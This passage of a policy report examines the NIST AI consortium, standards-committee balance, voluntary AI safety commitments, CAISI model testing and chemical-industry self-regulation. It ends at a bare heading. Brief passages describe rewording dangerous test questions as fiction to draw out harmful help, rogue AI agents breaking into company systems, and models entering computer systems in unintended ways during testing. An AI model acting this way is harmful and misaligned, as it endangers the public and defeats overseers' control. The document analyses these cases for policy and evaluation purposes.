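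The private-sector share in this study is a stand-in for how much money was at stake, so adding a bank to a committee would not necessarily delay it by a week. Simcoe also tested only how long agreement took, not whether companies' involvement made the standards better or worse. AI safety may be harder than internet standards in one respect. Most internet companies needed some common standard for their products to work together, while an AI developer can sell its model without a common safety test.

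### When the text moved against the companies

Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews contain some evidence against its bleaker conclusions. The few civil society members of JTC 21 were very active in its working groups and believed they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. The committee also resisted the push to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in full, but civil society members were not solely responsible, since interviewees credited the committee's experts in general and the Commission also objected.

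In both this dispute and the one over the Code, the critics could appeal to the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights, and the Commission could reject a text that neglected those rights. Two cases do not prove a rule, but they suggest that a minority does better when somebody with authority has to check the result against a public purpose.

The NIST consortium has no comparable law behind it, so the Center for Democracy & Technology could not argue that NIST broke a legal requirement by leaving whole AI systems out of its documentation draft.

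### Rules for balance

Under ANSI's traditional test of balance for standards committees, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other. The committee must also seek members from unrepresented groups.

The test depends on how a committee defines the groups. A committee of three AI developers, three banks and three universities passes if the developers count as producers and the banks as users, even though companies hold two-thirds of the seats. The limit also has to apply to whoever makes the final decision. In the *Allied Tube* case, an expert panel approved plastic conduit, but steel makers then packed the annual meeting to vote it down.

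ANSI's test does not apply to the NIST consortium because the consortium is not accredited and does not vote on standards. NIST's first-come, first-served selection also does not ensure balance. Companies and industry associations hold 113 of the 190 places. If they counted as a single interest, NIST would have to add 149 other members to bring their share down to a third. Federal law requires official advisory committees to be fairly balanced, but NIST set up the consortium through research agreements instead. Formal balance rules apply to a zero draft only after NIST hands it to a private standards body.

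Under a 2012 regulation, the EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in European standards work. They have a right to take part but cannot vote, and they have no automatic right to attend the international committees where many of the texts begin. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that participation was higher than usual in AI, but that its effect would become clear only after the votes. NIST has no similar scheme.

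An independent chair can help when a committee is stuck. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled a dispute in which each side holds out for its own proposal and the side with the better one tends to wait longer. Waiting therefore helps select good proposals, but it delays the standard. Letting a neutral person break the deadlock can improve the result, even if that person does not know which proposal is better. This result comes from a mathematical model, and the Code of Practice is a less clear-cut example. Its independent chairs finished the text in less than a year, but they still gave the developers separate meetings.

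NIST comes closest to this remedy because its own staff write the zero drafts. But no rule requires a neutral person to lead each task group, and without the leaders' names, outsiders cannot check whether one does.

Publishing comments lets readers trace a request into the final text. A US agency writing a binding regulation has to consider the public's comments and respond to the important ones. NIST invites comments on voluntary drafts but has no such duty. Publishing comments also would not reveal what members said in a task group before the draft came out. In the complaint that led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that JTC 21's minutes and its members' interests were also secret.

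### From membership to outcomes

There is fairly strong evidence that industry has a majority in both the NIST consortium and JTC 21, and that groups speaking for the public are a small minority. The evidence on how membership affects the standards themselves is much weaker. None of these studies compares the standards of a balanced committee with those of an unbalanced one, so we can't tell from them whether including more public-interest groups would have made a standard safer.

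NIST could allow a more direct test by releasing the comments and task group proposals it received on its documentation draft. Researchers could then list every change between the 2025 outline and the 2026 text and find out who had asked for it. The most informative changes would be those that a public-interest member requested and companies opposed. Researchers would also need to check the requests that NIST turned down, since a few accepted requests would mean little if it had rejected hundreds of similar ones.

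## What the NIST consortium delivered and how its purpose changed

NIST has not released the comments and proposals it received, so outsiders have to judge the consortium mainly by comparing what NIST published with what the government had asked for. Executive Order 14110 gave its tasks to NIST, which then drew up nine broader tasks for the consortium. In the consortium's founding notice in the Federal Register (2023), NIST wrote that many of the problems it wanted members to work on came from the order and from the roadmap for its AI Risk Management Framework. It expected much of the research to centre on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems".

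NIST delivered most of what the order requested, and mostly on time. How much the consortium's members helped is much harder to establish. NIST also began removing safety from the consortium's purpose less than a year and a half after founding it.

### The order's nine tasks

NIST summarised its part of President Biden's executive order as nine tasks, most of them due within 270 days, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline* gives as 26 July 2024. The consortium did not exist when Biden signed the order, and none of the nine tasks mentions it. NIST had to coordinate with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security on the main guidelines, according to the law firm Brownstein's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

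NIST has not published a breakdown of what consortium members contributed to the results, so the last column of the table lists the main contributors on the public record and mentions the consortium only where NIST has described a role for it.

| Task | Deadline | What NIST produced | Date | Main contributors on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the risk framework | 26 July 2024 | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | NIST staff, with an open public working group |
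| Secure development practices for generative AI | 26 July 2024 | SP 800-218A | 26 July 2024 | Mainly NIST staff |
| Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do | 26 July 2024 | Two evaluation programmes, NIST GenAI and ARIA | April and May 2024 | NIST staff; a consortium group has a role in ARIA under the 2026 plan |
| Testing environments | 26 July 2024 | Dioptra, software for testing how models withstand attack | 26 July 2024 | NIST |
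| Red-teaming guidelines for developers | 26 July 2024 | Guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | Mainly staff of the AI Safety Institute |
| Talks with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 27 April 2024 | Joint work on screening methods | 2024 | NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a separate body |
| Report on labelling and detecting synthetic content | 26 June 2024 | AI 100-4 | Draft in April 2024, final in November 2024 | Mainly NIST staff |
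| Guidelines on differential privacy, a way of limiting what data reveal about any one person | 29 October 2024 | SP 800-226 | Draft in December 2023, final in March 2025 | Mainly NIST staff |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | AI 100-5 | 26 July 2024 | Mainly NIST staff |

NIST released four of these products on 26 July 2024, the day they were due. It is harder to judge whether the report on synthetic content was on time, because the June deadline applied to a version for White House officials and NIST published the final text in November. NIST finished the privacy guidelines more than four months after their deadline, when the order was no longer in force.

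The most important gap is AI 800-1. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) focused especially on "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. AI 800-1 advises developers of such models to work out how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft and measure the risk before releasing it.

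NIST issued a second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, and took comments until March. It has apparently never finished the document. A year later, NIST presented AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 to its advisory committee as its guidelines for AI evaluations, without mentioning AI 800-1. Those three documents cover automated testing, statistics and monitoring after release. These are useful subjects, but none of the documents includes guidance on what a developer should do about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

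### The members' share of the work

Supporters of the consortium should be able to point to methods or data in NIST's publications that came from members. The earliest drafts are unlikely to contain any, because members had little time to contribute. NIST announced the first members on 8 February 2024 and released drafts of AI 600-1, SP 800-218A, AI 100-4 and AI 100-5 on 29 April, 81 days later. In that time members had to choose representatives, settle into working groups and learn what NIST wanted. They could still comment on the drafts, as could the public.

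AI 600-1 lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests about 200 actions in response. Most of the organised outside advice came from a public working group that NIST started in summer 2023, before the order or the consortium existed. More than 2,500 people joined, and none had to sign a CRADA.

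SP 800-218A extends NIST's existing advice on secure software to AI, for instance by recommending that developers check training data for tampering. NIST's cybersecurity staff wrote most of it and held a public workshop in January 2024, before the consortium's first members were announced. AI 100-4 surveys techniques such as watermarks, hidden labels in image files and software that tries to detect AI-generated content. NIST staff wrote it too, but the final version came out nine months after the consortium launched, so members had more opportunity to influence it.

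The members probably did some work during these months. NIST had sorted them into five working groups on generative AI risk, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security, which closely matched the order's tasks. In December 2024 they met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland, to review "the group's work to date", according to NIST. But FedScoop could find no public record of the consortium's goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell whether a given working group contributed heavily to a document such as AI 100-4 or never met.

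When CAISI asked the public about the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it received about 400 submissions. The consortium has never had that many members. But a good working group can spend months testing an idea, so sustained joint work is the fairest measure of what the consortium adds.

### Revocation and reworded agreements

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. NIST was no longer required to finish the nine tasks. The consortium survived because it was based on contracts between NIST and its members.

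In February, Fortune (2025) noted that revoking the order had not abolished the AI Safety Institute, but judged the institute "effectively done for anyway". Other news outlets had reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (about 15%).

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had changed the agreement for the institute's outside partners. According to the story, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* (reprinted by EMEA Tribune), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and instead asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This language comes almost directly from Executive Order 14179, which names human flourishing and economic competitiveness among its goals and calls for AI free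 from ideological bias.

NIST also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content, four months after publishing AI 100-4 on this subject. It seems to have changed the contracts before it changed its public description of the consortium, since its web page on the consortium, last updated on 14 March 2025, still listed content authentication among the nine areas of work and described the goal as "trustworthy and responsible AI".

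NIST could change the consortium's purpose simply by sending members a new contract. This flexibility, which supporters consider an advantage, allowed a new administration to redirect the members' work without public debate about whether it should.

The new priority also created a scientific problem. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, contrasted it with NIST's long-guarded reputation for being apolitical. NIST has studied bias in facial recognition for decades. That bias is fairly easy to define because researchers can compare how often a system mistakes one woman for another with how often it mistakes one man for another. To measure ideological bias in a chatbot's answer about taxes or abortion, researchers first have to decide what a neutral answer would be. Experts can disagree about that for political reasons even if they agree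 on every technical point.

### From safety to adoption

In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reported that the change had apparently been coming for some time. The institute's first director had announced in February that she was leaving, and none of its staff attended that month's AI summit in Paris. NIST now describes CAISI's work as supporting AI adoption, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems from adversaries.

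The British government had made a similar change earlier in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A critical article in Tech Policy Press argues that such changes affect what researchers study as well as how countries cooperate. A focus on security can still include some of the gravest safety risks, such as biological weapons, but it mostly leaves out harms to particular groups, such as discrimination in hiring.

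The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave the consortium the new job of helping to develop ways of measuring AI that would "promote the development of AI". The plan also asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST was still working on that revision in March 2026. It could eventually affect AI 600-1, the best-known document from the consortium's first year, because that document is based on the framework and three of its 12 risks concern information integrity, harmful bias and the environment.

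When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it said the members would "continue some of [their] previous work" but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also wanted them to help build a network of AI evaluators, invest in science that uses AI and promote American AI products. It presented the change as part of a wider strategy for American leadership in technology. The consortium's original documents had hinted at a possible conflict between selling AI and making it safe. NIST now asks many of the same companies both to measure AI and to help spread it.

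Suppose a task group finds that a popular kind of AI system gives harmful medical advice in 3% of difficult cases. A consortium devoted to safety would have a clear reason to publish the figure prominently. One that also promotes adoption might, without falsifying the result, present it as 97% accuracy or wait to publish it until developers had improved the systems.

Despite the new name, the consortium's purpose has only partly changed. The documentation, evaluation and chemical and biological security groups all deal with subjects from its first period, and NIST still wants expertise in security flaws and in explaining how systems reach their answers. But no group is devoted to workforce skills, dependencies between firms or the authentication of digital content, which were three of the original nine tasks. NIST no longer lists red-teaming among the expertise it seeks from members, although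 one group will study how language models can be attacked.

The term "super intelligence" on the current joining page, part of President Trump's renaming of AI, probably matters less. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reports that the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" while asking about a nationwide halt to flights. When NIST asks members for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance", it means what it used to call AI governance. Researchers unaware of the renaming could easily conclude from the page that the consortium now works on controlling machines far more capable than people.

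### Since August 2026

NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had slowed or stopped, though NIST has not said when. The documentation work continued during at least part of 2025, when NIST published its outline.

There is little public evidence of what has happened since August. NIST took comments on the documentation draft until mid-September and updated its joining page and member list on 20 October. By early December, it had apparently published no account of a task group meeting and no new document from any of the six groups. This does not prove that the groups are idle, because four months is a short time in standards work and NIST had to collect amended contracts from existing members and screen new applicants before some people could take part.

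Publishing even a short version of the activity list that NIST promises members would show whether the groups are keeping to schedule. It would reveal much less about a member's business than publishing the member's proposals.

### What members may say

When NIST still promised "open and transparent" work, it also published members' own statements of why they had joined, such as hoping to protect civil rights or improve benchmarks.

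The amended CRADA rules out such statements. It requires clearance of opinion articles, and every member must now use the same description from NIST, which gives the purpose of the work as "to promote innovative and secure development and use of AI".

A narrower ban on implied endorsements would have stopped companies from using their membership in advertisements. The broader rule also discourages complaints and stops members from taking credit for good work, and the lack of credit makes it harder to show that the consortium is worthwhile.

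Members can still criticise AI policy in general. The Federation of American Scientists, which remains on the member list, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not accept important AI outputs on faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence. The following month, one of its programme managers spoke to the Associated Press about the need for nonpartisan experts in government. Neither statement was about the consortium. NIST has not said how it would respond to public criticism of a task group, or whether it has ever refused to clear an article. Members who are unsure will probably say nothing, because a small organisation has more to lose from a dispute with NIST than it would gain from one article.

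### Who tests frontier models

The government tests the most advanced models outside the consortium. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with developers, under which Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

These memoranda of understanding now belong to CAISI, and they cover much more than a consortium CRADA. NIST's March 2026 slides describe three main benefits: access to models before and after deployment, confidential sharing of test results, and permission to break the developer's normal terms of use while looking for security flaws. Without that permission, a tester who tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions could lose access to it. The slides describe CRADAs as a source of private benchmarks and company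 data. They list METR, Scale AI, RAND and Carnegie Mellon as partners separately from the consortium's 290-plus organisations, although all four are also members.

CAISI also chairs a group of federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, that tests models for threats to national security. According to MeriTalk, CAISI is the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. The consortium therefore works mainly on methods. Its members can design a test, but CAISI decides whether to run it on an unreleased model and what to tell the members about the result.

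Suppose the consortium's chemical and biological group writes 100 questions to test whether a model will help someone make a toxin. CAISI tries them on an unreleased model, which gives useful help on 10. A CAISI tester then rewords the questions as parts of a novel, and the model helps with 60. CAISI can warn the developer in confidence, but if it doesn't tell the group, other laboratories will keep using a test that draws out only a sixth as many harmful answers as the reworded version. A short, anonymous summary of the flaw would let the group fix the test without revealing which model was tested.

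That exchange depends on CAISI being able to publish or share what it learns. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press contrasted CAISI's situation with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and use them to set national standards.

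CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there. The commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Critics fear politicians could soften or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think CAISI might gain money and influence.

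In August, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, the White House completed its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not published the text by September. The consortium's members include many of the people best qualified to find mistakes in such a framework, but any whom the White House did not consult privately cannot check it without seeing the text.

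The consortium is therefore at most an adviser on the government's most urgent safety questions. It could still do valuable work, because the quality of CAISI's tests depends on their methods, and a small centre cannot develop methods for every risk.

### Does survival show resilience?

This history can also be read more favourably, since the consortium outlived both the order that inspired it and the institute it was meant to support, despite predictions that the new administration would dismantle the government's AI safety work. The leading American AI developers have stayed in it. NIST was also working on AI long before Biden's order. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* traced the agency's work on speech recognition to the 1990s and quoted Laurie Locascio, then NIST's departing director, as saying "We've been doing this work for decades".

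On this view, voluntary membership and technical work protected the consortium. A regulator that could fine AI companies would have been a more obvious target for an administration that disliked regulation, and companies would have lobbied to close it. A group that writes documentation templates can be useful to governments of either party. Congress also gave NIST a role in AI through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so revoking Executive Order 14110 would not remove NIST's authority to work on the subject.

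This is a good explanation of why the consortium still exists, but it is less convincing as evidence that the consortium can carry out a safety mandate, because the parts that survived were mostly those the new government also wanted. NIST restarted the group researching chemical and biological risks, which fitted the government's interest in national security, and dropped content authentication, which did not fit its priorities. NIST says that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", so members have little assurance that a project will last beyond the next election.

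A standards project that needs the same government's support throughout could easily run out of time, even if its members agreed on everything. NIST's founding notice gave the consortium the task of authenticating content, and about 500 days later Wired reported that the task had disappeared from the agreements. The average internet standard in Simcoe's study took 774 days.

The zero drafts offer some protection against this. Once a private standards body has adopted a text, a new administration can withdraw its experts and stop promoting the standard, but it cannot rewrite the standard by amending a contract. By early December 2026, NIST had not finished transferring either of its two drafts to such a body.

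## Do companies follow safety standards that nothing obliges them to follow?

The NIST consortium has not yet helped produce a finished standard, so nobody can measure how many companies follow one. The closest evidence comes from other safety promises AI companies have made to the US government, and from older industries whose voluntary schemes have run long enough for researchers to study the results. Companies have kept some of these promises, mostly those that were easy to keep and that outsiders could check.

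### When compliance pays

A company that cares only about money will follow a safety standard if its gain from complying, plus the penalty it can expect to avoid, is at least as large as the cost:

B + p × F ≥ C

B is the private benefit of complying, such as extra sales to cautious customers or fewer lawsuits. F is the fine for breaking the standard, and p is the probability that somebody detects the breach and makes the company pay. C is the cost of complying, including any delay to the product.

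Suppose a standard would cost a developer $170 million, mostly by delaying a release, and bring it $40 million in benefits. The expected fine has to cover the remaining $130 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine must be at least $130 million divided by 0.3, or about $433 million, while with a 90% chance, about $144 million is enough.

Under a purely voluntary standard the fine is zero. This developer would then comply only if the benefit more than quadrupled, to $170 million.

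Real companies are less calculating than this. Some executives would pay for safety because they think it is right, and engineers may resign from a company that neglects it. B can include such motives, but they are hard to quantify, so the inequality is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what a particular company will do. The penalty can also be the suspension of a model instead of a fine, in which case the developer would lose all of that model's sales.

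### Free riding and audits

Some of the benefits of safety go to the whole industry, not just to the company that pays for it. Suppose ten developers can each spend $20 million on better safeguards. Each one that does so raises public trust in AI a little, which is worth $5 million to every company in the industry. If all ten spend the money, each receives $50 million in benefits for the $20 million it spent.

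But a company that leaves the safeguards to the other nine still gains $45 million and spends nothing. Adding its own safeguards would cost it $20 million and earn it only $5 million more, so it does better by free riding, whatever the others decide. If all ten companies do this, none of them gains anything.

Audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company did what it promised, can help by raising the chance of detection. In the developer's case, raising it from 30% to 90% cuts the necessary fine by two-thirds. This matters because laws usually cap fines, and a small developer might go bankrupt before paying $433 million.

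Audits also help customers reward only the companies that follow a standard. Customers who cannot tell these companies from ones that only claim to comply will reward both equally. A developer could then collect the $40 million benefit without spending the $170 million, so the benefit would no longer be a reason to comply. At a 30% chance of detection, the necessary fine would rise to about $567 million. If an auditor published the results, only a developer that had complied would get the benefit, provided the auditor was willing to report a paying client's failures.

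### The 2023 commitments

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the learned numbers needed to copy a model), label AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on what their models could do. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

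*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched the 16 companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had met each indicator. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

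The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes advice on how to carry out such commitments, which may have helped its members. But they are also among the largest developers, so they have more staff to write safety documents and get more requests from journalists to see them.

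All 16 companies earned one point for belonging to the NIST consortium, a forum where companies could share information, so joining was evidently one of the easiest promises to keep. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for membership because they found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their separate testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

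Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them made no image or sound models and passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%. Six of these eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a technical standard for such labels. Of the eight, only those six earned full marks.

This fits the claim that companies are more likely to adopt a standard they helped write. The sample is small, though, and the six may have joined the coalition because they already planned to label their content.

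Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none scored more than two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure is impossible, because the average would have been only 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two-thirds.

The low score probably reflects a lack of disclosure more than carelessness. A developer that keeps its weights secret would lose a very valuable asset if somebody stole them, so it has a strong private incentive to protect them. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in public.

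Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects their whole study, because they measured what companies disclosed, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. The scores can also be too high. Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were so vague that the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company had also done things that worked against the goal.

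The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results.

### When a promise becomes expensive

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest independent scoring of AI developers. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine American, Chinese and European companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They judged the quality of each company's safety practices, whether or not it had made any promises.

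Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last even though it had signed the EU's Code of Practice the year before. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced systems.

These grades depend heavily on the judgement of seven experts. The institute averages their marks and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire also took the top five places. They may well be the most careful, but they also gave the experts more evidence, and answering the questionnaire is one of the indicators.

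The institute's findings on pause pledges are more telling than the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute found that all four had since weakened or dropped these pledges, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

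The inequality helps explain the retreat. A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause when its models are years away from the danger level. As they approach it, pausing could lose the company months of sales to its rivals, while there is still no fine for breaking the promise. The fact that companies keep a pledge in its first year is therefore weak evidence that they will keep it when their models are close to the danger level.

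Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All of them want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This condition is reasonable, but it means none of them has to act until somebody organises such an agreement.

### Early access for the government

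President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a more specific test of voluntary cooperation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a scheme under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model. The government would have up to 30 days to examine the model before the developer released it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

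The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the leading American developers were already cooperating with CAISI. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their models (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). In late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not joined, and the administration was pressing it to do so (Stanciuc, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, 2026).

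On 4 August officials went through the finished scheme with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Uptake was quick and nearly complete for a voluntary scheme.

But a company can agree to a scheme without submitting every qualifying model, and outsiders cannot work out how many the companies have submitted. The test for which models qualify is classified, and only participating companies receive the scheme's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If a company submitted two models and released a third without review, the public could not tell whether the third fell below the threshold or the company had broken its word. Even the companies may sometimes be unsure whether a model qualifies.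 A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine what the scheme covers.

The scheme also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That excludes the leading Chinese models, which worry officials most, so high uptake among the companies involved is a poor measure of how much of the danger the scheme covers. Some American makers of open-weight models are unhappy about the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved.

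The companies also had reasons besides goodwill to agree. The government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, starting in June with an export-control order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. A developer that saw this could reasonably conclude that refusing a 30-day review might lead to a longer delay.

Five developers had agreed to early testing before the suspension, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, somewhat overstated the case when he called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". But the threat probably influenced Meta, which agreed only after the suspension.

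The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers refused to take part, if the definition of a qualifying model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Major developers have mostly taken part so far, but the scheme's secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the definition is too narrow or the review too short. The scheme is better evidence that companies cooperate with a government that can stop their products than that they would cooperate without any pressure.

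### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of 29 September 2026, places greater demands on the companies themselves. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an accord with four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no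 legal duties.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

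This is a clear improvement on 2023. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that has not hired one will have to admit it or avoid the question. Outside auditors also address one of the main weaknesses of the earlier commitments, which left each company to report on its own progress.

The later steps are much harder to check. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also set their own minimum standards, so a company could pass by setting a lax one, as under Google's proposed audits. For example, the accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had done so during testing. A company whose standard required staff to review a model's internet access once a year could pass its audit even if the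 model broke into somebody's server between reviews.

None of the announced steps requires a company to publish its standards or the auditor's findings. Outsiders will be able to compare the six standards and see which is weakest if the companies publish both anyway, but if they publish neither, the public will know only that they hired auditors and held meetings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually let all the auditors apply the same test. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its measures into law later.

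### Chemicals

The chemical industry has a much longer record. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. For many years members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to certify it.

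Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year, so King and Lenox could compare each factory's pollution with the amount expected for its size and industry. They found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members.

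This pattern could mean that dirty companies joined to benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones, a form of free riding, or that companies with the worst problems had the most difficulty fixing them. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate these explanations in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). Their statistical methods accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

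Both studies rely on factories' own reports of their pollution. If Responsible Care led its members to report their releases more honestly, they would look dirtier compared with non-members than they really were. Still, neither study gives evidence that the codes made members cleaner.

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents at plants by more than two-thirds. A likely explanation is that members put more effort into preventing accidents because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. For AI, this suggests that companies will be quicker to follow a voluntary standard that protects their own systems than one that prevents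 discrimination against people who never chose their product.

The trade association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s. The studies above mostly cover the earlier period, so they are evidence only against self-regulation without audits.

### Cars

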